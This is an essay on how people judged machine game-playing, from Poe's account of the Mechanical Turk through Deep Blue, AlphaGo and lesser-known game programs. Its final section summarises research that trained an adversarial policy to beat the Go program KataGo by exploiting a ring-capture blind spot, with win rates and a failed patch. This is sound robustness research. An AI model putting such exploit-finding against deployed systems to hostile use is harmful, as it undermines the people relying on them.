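Four years after Babbage called addition almost mechanical, Edgar Allan Poe used the same idea in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) to argue that no mere machine could play chess. He was writing about the Turk, a turbaned figure that sat at a large box and moved chess pieces with a mechanical arm. A human player hid inside the box. The Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen had built the Turk around 1770 to entertain the Empress Maria Theresa, and a later owner, Johann Maelzel, brought it to America. Its opponents included Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon.

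Poe reported that many capable engineers took the Turk for a real machine and therefore thought it the most astonishing invention in history. He agreed that it would be if they were right. But he argued that a calculation is "fixed and determinate". The data settle the first step and each step settles the next, so it is easy to imagine wheels following the same path. In chess, no move has to follow from the one before. Different onlookers would recommend different moves, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. Even if the Turk's own moves were determined, the "indeterminate will" of its opponent would keep interrupting them. Poe concluded that there was no analogy between the Turk and Babbage's calculating engine. He thought one could prove, as one proves a theorem and without looking in the box, that a mind was operating the Turk.

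The argument confuses the rules of chess with a rule for playing it. The rules of chess leave a player about 35 moves to choose from, but a programmer can add a rule that picks one, such as choosing the move with the best minimax score. The position then determines the move as strictly as 47 × 86 determines 4,042. The opponent's free will makes no difference, because the machine only has to compute a reply to each new position, not foresee the game. An adding machine likewise works even though nobody can predict which number a clerk will enter next.

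In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo demonstrated a machine that played the ending of king and rook against king without human help. Babbage, whose calculating machine Poe had used as his example of a mere calculator, also thought a machine could play chess. He had sketched plans for one after playing two games against the Turk, as Ensmenger records, and later argued that his unbuilt Analytical Engine could play.

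Still, Poe was right that there was a person in the box and that chess is much harder for a machine than arithmetic. He also based his admiration on what the feat would demand of a machine, which most later commentators did not do. In 1841 he changed his mind about the game. At the start of *The Murders in the Rue Morgue* he called chess an "elaborate frivolity" in which people mistake the complex for the profound, and said that draughts was a better test of the intellect. Ashford (2017), in *The Mechanical Turk*, wonders whether Poe had heard about the Analytical Engine in the meantime. If he had, he would be a very early case of the AI effect, but Ashford has no direct evidence that he had.

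### The standing of chess

Few people shared Poe's later opinion. Writers from Franklin to Goethe used chess as a metaphor for war, politics and love. In the 1950s and 1960s, the computer industry assumed that chess players were clever and asked for them in advertisements for programmers. One of IBM's early programmers was a US Open chess champion, and Turing and Shannon were both keen amateur players. So the people who made chess a test of machine intelligence often played it themselves, and they may have had a flattering view of what it tests.

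They also had practical reasons. Ensmenger points out that chess had a standard notation, a huge library of recorded games and, from the 1950s, numerical ratings of players. Programmers could show that a chess program had improved from one year to the next, which people working on translation or reasoning could not easily do. Go has equally precise rules, but few people outside Asia played it. Chess therefore owed its place in AI partly to convenience, but the public could easily have taken researchers' decades of work on it as further proof of its depth. In January 1989, Lawson's *The Pentagon Plays Chess* told readers of *The Spectator* that the computer industry had always used chess, above all other tests, to compare machine intelligence with natural intelligence.

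*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants to measure how closely chess skill is related to intelligence in people. Chess skill correlated at about 0.24 with each of four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Each correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill. If both traits follow a bell curve, the better reasoner of two randomly chosen players is also the better chess player about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated.

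The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was 0.32 in young people and 0.11 in adults, and 0.32 in unranked players compared with 0.14 in ranked ones. All the adults were ranked and most of the young people were not, so the effect of age can't be separated from that of skill. The ranked players were also unusually similar in strength, which lowers any correlation, much as height predicts little among professional basketball players. The lower correlations therefore don't establish that intelligence matters less as players improve. For full IQ tests, the average correlation was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it rests on six results and rises to 0.24 without one extreme result from a group of elite young players.

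None of these figures compares players with non-players. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the average was about 120, well above the population's 100, so chess may attract clever people even if cleverness does little to distinguish good players from very good ones. The popular belief therefore has some basis, but much less than the game's reputation suggests. The strongest correlation Burgoyne and colleagues found was with numerical ability (0.35), a skill that had lost most of its prestige by then. These correlations were measured in people, so even a perfect one would not be evidence about machines.

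### What the predictions said

Shannon's dilemma, whether to accept mechanised thinking or narrow the concept of thinking, arises because three statements cannot all be true: good chess requires thinking, this machine plays good chess, and this machine does not think. Accepting mechanised thinking means giving up the last statement, while narrowing the concept preserves it by changing what "thinking" means. Another option, which Shannon did not list separately, is to keep the meaning and conclude that good chess never required thinking. The difference between the last two options is important for judging the critics of Deep Blue, because redefining a word to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is an evasion, whereas giving up a belief that the facts have refuted is good reasoning.

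Shannon also hoped in 1949 that work on chess would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems of greater significance" (quoted in *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga 2007). Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon expected more. They wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (*When machines take over* (Anicker 2025) traces the line to their paper, though writers often credit it to a later one by Simon.) People tend to leave out their condition that the machine had to choose good moves for the right reasons. They valued computer chess as an attempt to simulate human thought. In the same period Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

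The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made nearly the opposite forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Programs might one day beat anyone at chess, he speculated, but they would be general intelligences, as temperamental as people, and might refuse a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

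Kasparov reasoned similarly. He said in 1989 that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he considered impossible. Both men doubted that machines would win because they linked chess to general intelligence. They were projecting human traits onto machines, but this led them to expect too little of machines, at least at chess. In January 1988 a journalist in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said, according to Scientific American (1990). Ten months later Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

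Kasparov played Deep Thought in October 1989 and won both games easily. He told Sports Illustrated (*It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0*, 1989) that he had played "to protect the human race", and that chess needs "fantasy and intuition" as well as computation. He added that if he lost, nobody would care about human chess any more. That forecast was wrong too, since people kept watching human chess after programs became stronger. Anicker writes that no elite player can now hope to win a single game against the best program, yet for the same article he studied 271 hours of expert commentary on human championship events played between 2013 and 2024.

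### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996, examining about 100 million positions a second. It won the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer in a tournament setting, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. Kasparov went on to win the match 4–2. In the game he lost, the machine offered him a pawn with no obvious way of winning it back. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said it gave him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

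A New York Times article that appeared as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* in The Spokesman-Review contains most of the positions that people would take a year later. Simon admitted that he had not expected calculating power to bring computers level with people, but he still called what Deep Blue did "thinking", because it also had ways of recognising useless lines and dropping them. The philosopher John Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial, since every position has a best move. He thought building a machine that found such moves better than people was no more important than building a pocket calculator.

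Hofstadter reversed his view in the same article. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, because a machine can bypass deep thinking at chess just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. Hofstadter was speaking just after Deep Blue had lost a match, more than a year before its 1997 victory, although Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to that victory. Hofstadter attributed his change of mind to a decade of progress in computer chess.

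The rematch took place in Manhattan in May 1997, on a set built to look like a professor's study. Deep Blue now had 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game and resigned the second. The next three were draws. In the sixth, he played an opening he had not used since 1982, made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

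The second game had unsettled Kasparov. He offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it as chess computers usually did, but it declined. He later wrote that it had shown "a very human sense of danger", as quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014). He also suspected that a person had helped it, and asked IBM for its records. Poe had likewise inferred that the Turk had a hidden player, though he did so because it could play at all, not because of the kind of move it made.

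*Newsweek* had billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards, Charles Krauthammer's column "Be Afraid" compared the machine to an ape straightening its back and uttering its first words. Many other writers hurried to reassure readers. *Time*'s "How Hard Is Chess" said that Deep Blue had beaten the champion but had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. As with ENIAC, the headlines are better evidence about editors than about readers, and IBM's publicity team worked hard to get them. Still, editors evidently thought that a chess result, unlike a spreadsheet, raised the question of whether machines can have minds.

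The philosopher Tim van Gelder noted in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) that people lose to pocket chess machines and other gadgets thousands of times a day without anyone noticing. A pocket machine plays the same prestigious game as Deep Blue, so prestige alone cannot explain the excitement over this match. Logistello beat a champion at Othello and got little notice, so a champion's defeat alone cannot explain it either. The two together fit both cases, though so does the fact that Deep Blue played far better than a pocket machine. IBM's publicity also helped draw attention to the match.

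The effect of understanding the method is less clear. Hofstadter and Searle both thought less of the feat because of how machines play. But a 1997 essay in the archive of the Washington Examiner explains the same method, says that computers "simply calculate", and still expresses amazement at Deep Blue's style: "Machines are not supposed to play this way."

By 2010 Kasparov himself was less impressed. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", and added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock did not make him feel any better. He may have changed his mind because he had by then seen the machine's records, because strong chess programs had become cheap household goods, or because he had had thirteen years to get over the loss.

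### The move that came from a bug

Later writers have attributed Kasparov's alarm to a programming error that produced a move he mistook for deep strategy. Their source is Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, who told the statistician Nate Silver in an interview for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the program had failed to select a move and had played one at random. According to Coldewey, in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, Campbell told Silver only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue".

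The evidence for the bug itself is fairly good. Campbell was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault in his own machine, though he was speaking fifteen years later.

The bug probably did not produce the famous move, although the popular version of the story says it did. Boyd (2015) and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* both place the random move in the first game, which Kasparov won. The move that made him suspicious was the 36th of the second game, according to ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*. Klint Finley, reporting on Silver's book for *Wired*, treated the two moves as one, linking the bug to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise of "an incredibly refined move" that had unsettled Kasparov. But Seirawan was describing a defensive move by a player who was ahead. Deep Blue was losing the first game and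 won the second, so his description fits the second game much better.

Silver himself argues, more carefully, that the random move in the first game convinced Kasparov that the machine could calculate further ahead than it really could, so he went into the second game already shaken. This is possible, but nobody has shown it, and according to Hoekenga, Kasparov said after the first game that the computer had played just as he expected. Boyd concludes that we will never fully understand how the move affected him.

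There is better evidence that Kasparov overrated his opponent. He resigned the second game in a position that fans on the internet soon showed he could have drawn, apparently because he trusted that the machine had left him no way out. Records that IBM later released also showed that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes. An observer can learn little from a strong move about the process behind it, and Kasparov, despite his deep knowledge of chess, seems to have assumed that the machine was thinking what a strong human would have been thinking.

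### "Brute force"

The most common complaint about Deep Blue was that it had won by brute force. It could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Anicker estimates that a grandmaster examines perhaps 100 per move. Noam Chomsky compared Deep Blue's win to a bulldozer winning a weightlifting competition.

The complaint is correct about how people play. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud over positions from tournament games. The grandmasters considered better possibilities than the players just below them, but not more of them. Later, the psychologist Neil Charness followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters, and found that he had learned more about chess but searched no more widely than at the start. So chess is hard for people mostly because they have to learn so much, and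 Deep Blue managed with much less knowledge by calculating on a scale no person could.

Deep Blue did have some chess knowledge. Its evaluation function weighed up to 8,000 features of a position, most of which the IBM team set by hand with advice from grandmasters. For instance, a rook scored more on an open line of squares than behind an enemy pawn, and more again near the centre of the board. "Brute force" is therefore a somewhat unfair description, although features like these are no use outside chess.

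People use the phrase to make two different objections. One is that Deep Blue was not intelligent because it did not play as people do. Hofstadter's aeroplane example shows the flaw in this, since nobody denies that aeroplanes fly, even though they don't fly as birds do. The other is that Deep Blue's method would not carry over to other problems, which is a much better objection because it can be checked. Davis gave Deep Blue the most generous test, by asking what else it could do with chess. It could not say what checkmate was, or work out that a bishop on a black square can never reach a white one because bishops move diagonally. A child knows these things after one lesson. It was easy to misread the win because people expect anyone who can beat a grandmaster to know them too.

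*AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review of a history of computer chess, made the most detailed case that chess research had gone wrong. It appeared in *Science* less than a month after the match. Researchers liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple system on which to study general principles. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", compared the obsession with tournaments to geneticists spending their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. He said this would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

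He named three things that human players do and that tournament programs had given up or never done. People dismiss most moves at once, using a judgement that may be wrong. Early programs did this too, but programmers mostly abandoned it around 1969 because the programs sometimes threw out good moves. (Alpha-beta pruning is safer because it never changes the result.) People also notice when a move resembles one they have already rejected, and drop it unless something has changed. An early Soviet program could do this, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

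Finally, people divide a position into parts, think about each part and then consider how the parts interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as before, but a program that treats the board as a whole would face too many possible moves to search deeply. He expected problems harder than chess to require all three abilities, and cited the weakness of Go programs as evidence. As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine.

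McCarthy had a good argument that Deep Blue's designers had learned less than they might have, but it is less clear that anyone could have learned more from chess at the time. Programs that examined only promising moves kept losing to programs that examined every move. McCarthy was also confident that a program could play champion-level chess with enormously less computation. AlphaZero partly supported this in 2017 by winning while searching far fewer positions, although it needed far more arithmetic to score each one.

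### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Supporters of AI often reply that critics treated chess as the test of intelligence until a machine passed it, then picked another test. Henry Lieberman of the MIT Media Lab told Hoekenga that AI "tends to lose its successes", and compared it to a magic trick that no longer seems magical once you have seen how it works. Even IBM said publicly that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence because it did not imitate human thought, a claim the computer scientist Richard Korf objected to before the 1997 match.

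It is fair to accuse people of changing the test to avoid admitting that a machine has passed if they once said that winning at chess by any method would prove intelligence, but not if they objected to the method all along. Newell, Shaw and Simon had asked for moves made for the right reasons 39 years before the match. In 1989 the chess programmers Mikhail Donskoy and Jonathan Schaeffer called the dominance of minimax search AI's "fall from grace", and thought it unfortunate that the field had found such a powerful idea so early. As builders of chess programs, they had good reason to want chess to count. If anyone changed their standard, it was Simon, and he changed it in the machine's favour. In 1958 he had valued computer chess as a simulation of human thought, but in 1996 he was willing to call a very different process thinking.

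Searle did not change his standard either. He said both before and after the match that human intelligence requires consciousness. No chess result could have counted for or against that view, so we can't use his dismissal of Deep Blue to judge how fast AI was progressing.

The day after the match, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said on television that it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent like us. *Blues for Deep Blue*, in The Wilson Quarterly, says he had claimed in 1992 that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. If he did, he should have conceded more after the match. But Dreyfus told Hoekenga that he had never made a claim about what was possible, and had only listed what computers could not do at the time. The title of his 1992 book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, fits his account slightly better.

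Kasparov and Hofstadter are the best cases for the accusation, because both had said in print that a machine able to beat the champion would have general intelligence, and both then denied that Deep Blue had it. But Deep Blue had won without being able to write a play or discuss poetry, which they had said such a machine could do. The right response was to give up the belief that winning required general intelligence, and Hofstadter did so openly. Having been wrong about chess, he would have made a second mistake if he had insisted, for the sake of consistency, that Deep Blue must be generally intelligent.

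A made-up example shows why this can look like cheating. Suppose that before the match someone puts the odds that Deep Blue is generally intelligent at 1 to 99. They also think a machine with general intelligence would certainly win, and one without it would have a 1 in 100 chance. The win multiplies the odds by 100, to 100 to 99, or slightly better than even. Then they learn that the machine cannot answer the question about the bishop, which any general intelligence that plays chess could answer. The odds fall almost to zero, and they conclude that the figure of 1 in 100 was far too low. They have applied the same test throughout and now have more evidence, but to an onlooker they seem to have been ready to be impressed by a win and then refused to be.

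So the critics had learned something true on the main point, because Deep Blue's win proved that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence. That is enough to explain why chess lost its standing as a test, even if people didn't resent machines or get bored with them. But people may have had those motives too. They learned how the machine worked at the same time as they learned that it had won, so separating the effects of these two discoveries takes an experiment, such as those the psychologists Santoro and Monin later ran.

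But some critics learned too little from chess. If a game that seemed to need insight had turned out to need mostly calculation, other activities might too. The writer in Time saw this, and concluded that machines could do all sorts of things people had thought only minds could do. In the interview where he gave up on chess, Hofstadter still placed music and literature above it because they have emotional depths that chess lacks, and said he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level. He may have been right that they are harder. But he was again judging what a machine would need by what the activity is like for a person, which is how he had gone wrong about chess in 1979. In the same article, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested a computer that plays Go or one that can fill in a tax form without getting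 audited.

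## Go, and games with less prestige

### Go takes over from chess

Saffo's guess about Go was a good one. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, recalled critics saying that IBM had tailored its methods to one narrow problem and that Go would be a better test. The critics had a point, because Go programs of the 1990s were so weak that success plainly required something Deep Blue lacked. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and people rarely give more than nine. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game at the US Go Congress in August 1998 in which The Many Faces of Go, one of the top programs, started with 29 extra stones and still lost to Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player.

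Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) recall that many people took Deep Blue's win to mean that computers would eventually triumph at any game. But in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search worthless for the game and said a program would have to "play smart like a person". The computer designer Danny Hillis suggested that Go might be the fruit fly for studying intuition, as chess had been for logic. ChessBase's *Forget chess* quoted him but considered it far more likely that number-crunching would win first, as it had in chess.

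Later forecasts were shorter. Hsu gave it ten years in 2007. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search, also said "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two years later. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) says this happened a decade before many experts had thought possible. He heads DeepMind, so he has reason to emphasise the pessimistic forecasts. His claim is true of Hut's forecast and roughly true of Coulom's, but Hsu's was only a year out.

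Hsu was right about the date, but he wrongly expected a search like Deep Blue's to be enough. Fotland was right that it would not be. But if he meant his remark literally, he wrongly assumed that a program that couldn't win by brute force would have to play as people do. Kasparov and Hofstadter had made the same mistake about chess, and it again led people to expect too little of machines. Hut may have predicted a hundred years simply because the programs of 1997 were obviously still so weak.

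By early 2016, some writers had already turned from Go to other games. Before Lee played AlphaGo, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* named ten-player poker as the last game in which people still outplayed machines.

### The match in Seoul

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, made sure people would notice AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind (2016) announced five games at a luxury hotel, with a $1 million prize, and called Lee "legendary". He had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

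The best-remembered moment is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge, but one line further from the edge than players considered sound. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes it as the apparent turning point and as a move that "would never be played by a human player". Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) reports that almost all the commentators agreed, and that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. According to *Neuron Makers*, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten and DeepMind had then hired, also thought it was not a human move, and found it beautiful.

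Lee said after the game that he was "quite speechless" and that AlphaGo had played almost perfectly. He later said he had thought the program was "based on probability calculation", but this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

If "creative" means producing something new and good, Lee was right. But he had also been right before he changed his mind, because AlphaGo did choose the move by calculating probabilities. The engineers put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search gives each move a bonus in proportion to that probability, and reduces it each time the move is tried. A rival move with a probability of one half starts with a bonus 5,000 times as large. After about 5,000 trials of the rival, the two bonuses are equal, and if the results have been similar, the search will try the unlikely move. If that move does well, the search keeps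 returning to it. So the program needs no special faculty to play a move that its network rates as very unlikely.

People also made too much of the figure of 1 in 10,000. The network's first guess at a player's move was often wrong, so its estimates for very rare moves are rough. Humans can also play moves that unlikely. DeepMind's team gave about the same odds to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which AlphaGo answered badly and lost.

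In 1996 Kasparov admired a move of Deep Blue's because it seemed "extremely human", and twenty years later commentators admired a move of AlphaGo's because it didn't seem human at all. In both cases, strong players did not expect the move from a machine and then saw that it worked. Their surprise shows only that they had misjudged the machine.

### Seoul, Beijing and the West

If prestige explains admiration, AlphaGo should have impressed East Asia most, and the audience figures are consistent with that. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams of the games, that a hashtag for the match drew 200 million page views on the social network Weibo, and that sales of Go boards surged in South Korea. For the United States, it reported only a jump in searches for Go rules and boards. About 100,000 people watched the first game on the English-language YouTube stream,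 according to International Business Times' *DeepMind’s AI Program AlphaGo Beats Go World Champion Lee Se-dol*. The British Go Association counted 80,000 people watching the second game online.

(*Timeline of AlphaGo* puts the worldwide audience at over 200 million. That may be right, but it is suspiciously close to the number of Weibo page views, and one person can view a page many times.)

These numbers are weaker evidence for prestige than they look, because a larger audience doesn't mean that each viewer was more impressed. Silver and Hassabis say in *AlphaGo* (2016) that more than 40 million people play Go, and most of them live in East Asia. The tens of millions of Chinese viewers could therefore be mostly players, who watched because they play the game themselves. The champion was also Korean, and the games began in the early afternoon in Seoul, when it was four in the morning in London.

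Television audiences also depend on what broadcasters show. Neither China's state television nor the video site Youku showed AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, Sixth Tone reported, and devoted fans had to follow the moves on virtual boards. The fall in the television audience over the previous fourteen months therefore doesn't show that Chinese interest had collapsed.

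Governments also responded to the match, whereas it is hard to think of a calculator that affected a national budget. Two days after the last game in Seoul, the South Korean government announced that it would spend about a trillion won ($860 million) on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials can hardly have designed such a programme in two days, so the match probably affected its timing and presentation more than the decision to create it. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, cited by the Computer History Museum, calls the match China's "Sputnik moment" and argues that it led the country to invest billions of dollars in AI. That is one man's explanation, and China had other reasons to compete with the United States.

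Western newspapers covered the match heavily even though few of their readers played Go. The American Go Association's *Lee Sedol defeats AlphaGo in masterful comeback* (2016) collects headlines from eight large outlets, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. A similar list by the British Go Association includes the *Daily Mail*, Sky News and two BBC radio stations. The lists show that coverage was broad, but enthusiasts compiled them, so their counts cannot be compared with coverage of other matches.

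Ordinary prestige cannot explain this Western interest, because most Western readers had no opinion of Go. But they had been hearing for years that computers couldn't play it. A *Wired* article excerpted in Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) described Go as the pastime of emperors and generals, and expert play as one of AI's "greatest unsolved riddles". So Western readers admired AlphaGo partly because they knew its task was hard for machines, which is an exception to the idea that people ignore machine difficulty. But they couldn't have judged that difficulty themselves, and had to learn from the press that Go was harder for computers than chess.

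### Backgammon, checkers and Othello

Between 1979 and 1997, programs also played the champions of three less prestigious games. Together with the chess and Go matches, these make a rough natural experiment, because the contest is much the same each time while the game's prestige and the program's method vary.

| Game | Program | Match | How the program judged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | BKG 9.8 | Beat Luigi Villa 7–1, 1979 | Hand-written function |
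| Checkers | Chinook | Six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew, 1994 | Mostly hand-tuned function, plus tables of solved endings |
| Chess | Deep Blue | Beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½, 1997 | Features weighted mostly by hand |
| Othello | Logistello | Beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0, 1997 | Function fitted to examples |
| Go | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | Neural networks |

BKG 9.8, written by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at any major board game, eighteen years before Deep Blue. Two dice can fall in 21 different ways and each roll allows about 20 plays, so a player looking ahead faces more than 400 possibilities at every turn. BKG therefore relied on judging positions well rather than looking far ahead, and its win could not be dismissed as brute force. But Berliner admitted that his program had been lucky with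 the dice and that Villa, the champion, had played better. A single short backgammon match proves little, so people who paid little attention to this one were partly right.

Chinook took the checkers title from Tinsley by forfeit. Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years, two of them to Chinook in a 1992 match that he won. In their 1994 rematch, he withdrew because of illness after six draws, and he died of cancer the next year. Chinook never beat him in a match, so the muted response may have had little to do with the standing of checkers.

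In 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, after calculations that had begun in 1989. Nobody has done this for chess. A program using their results can never lose, which shows far greater mastery than Deep Blue's win. But there was no match, and the public paid much less attention. This suggests that people respond more to a contest than to how well the machine plays.

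Logistello is the best comparison with Deep Blue because its win was the most one-sided of the five and came only three months after Deep Blue's. Othello isn't easy for people either, since Logistello's opponent, a world champion, didn't win a game. Days before that match, Science News (1997) quoted the organiser of a computer-games event, who said that programs now had the edge over people in several games, although none had been near championship level ten years earlier. Researchers soon forgot too. Silver and Hassabis's list of games that computers had mastered included noughts and crosses (1952), checkers, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Atari video games, but not backgammon or Othello.

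Prestige fits this pattern well, but so do other factors, and five matches are too few to separate their effects. IBM and Google spent heavily on their matches, whereas the programs for the other three games came mostly from universities and lone researchers. Kasparov and Lee were much more famous than Murakami, and chess and Go have many more serious players than Othello. By the time of Logistello's match, a computer beating a champion was no longer news. These factors are also not independent of prestige, because a company that wants publicity will choose a prestigious game, and prestigious games make their champions famous.

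### Learning, mystery or standing

People who were impressed by AlphaGo often gave a different reason, that it had learned to play. In a 1999 review, the computer scientist Epstein granted that programs played many board games as well as experts or better, but pointed out that human players learn, plan and draw on several kinds of knowledge. AlphaGo partly answered that objection, and Google's *AlphaGo* contrasted the program's learning with the search trees of traditional AI.

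But earlier programs had also learned. Logistello's author, Michael Buro, had a computer fit the weights in its evaluation function to millions of positions. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, is closer to AlphaGo. It was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It reached roughly the level of the best human players and found opening moves that experts had thought inferior but then adopted. The public heard very little about it compared with IBM's chess machine. So learning was not enough to make a game program famous, though TD-Gammon never played a televised match against a champion, and AlphaGo learned a much harder game.

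People were still right to notice learning, since the method carries over to other tasks. But TD-Gammon had already used it in 1992, 24 years before AlphaGo astonished people who had ignored the earlier program.

People may have been impressed by AlphaGo because nobody could explain its moves. Those who knew the program best do tend to sound calmer, as one would expect if understanding a method reduces admiration for it. Dean, who teaches AlphaGo at Cornell, writes that its parts are fairly standard and agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "really a very, very simple program". But Hassabis understands AlphaGo as well as anyone, and he still calls move 37 creative. He also has a company to promote, so neither his view nor the engineer's settles the matter.

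Some people were mistaken about how AlphaGo worked. Physics World reported its win as a victory for "the brute force of computation", the usual complaint about Deep Blue. Training AlphaGo did take an enormous amount of computation, but it searched far more selectively than Deep Blue, so a reader of that report might have been unimpressed because of a method AlphaGo did not use.

Go's standing clearly mattered to people who played it. In 2014 Lee called it "incomparably more subtle and intellectual" than chess, and part of the sadness in Seoul was about losing that distinction. For everyone else, Go's reputation as the game computers couldn't play probably mattered more. We can't tell from a handful of historical matches how a given person would have reacted to the same program playing Othello, though an experiment could test this.

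### A blind spot in the strongest programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested an assumption that most of AlphaGo's admirers had made, that a program that could beat Lee Sedol must understand Go at least as well as he did. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learned by methods much like AlphaZero's. They trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could look up how KataGo would respond in any position, but it had no access to KataGo's internal settings and could only make legal moves. It learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

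The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. One could reasonably call this a quirk of the rules, and a simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the restricted version.

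This attack exploits a real weakness in KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside to capture it. Any decent amateur would see the danger and save the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until near the end, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but even with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily, and professionals would too, even though they lose to KataGo.

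One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

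In ordinary play, the best Go programs still have the advantage over people. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He received two extra stones because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He lost the first game badly but won the other two, and the Korean headline *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) described the comeback as "human hope". Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in ordinary play, although a weaker player who knew about the ring could beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine.

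The weakness has been hard to repair. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

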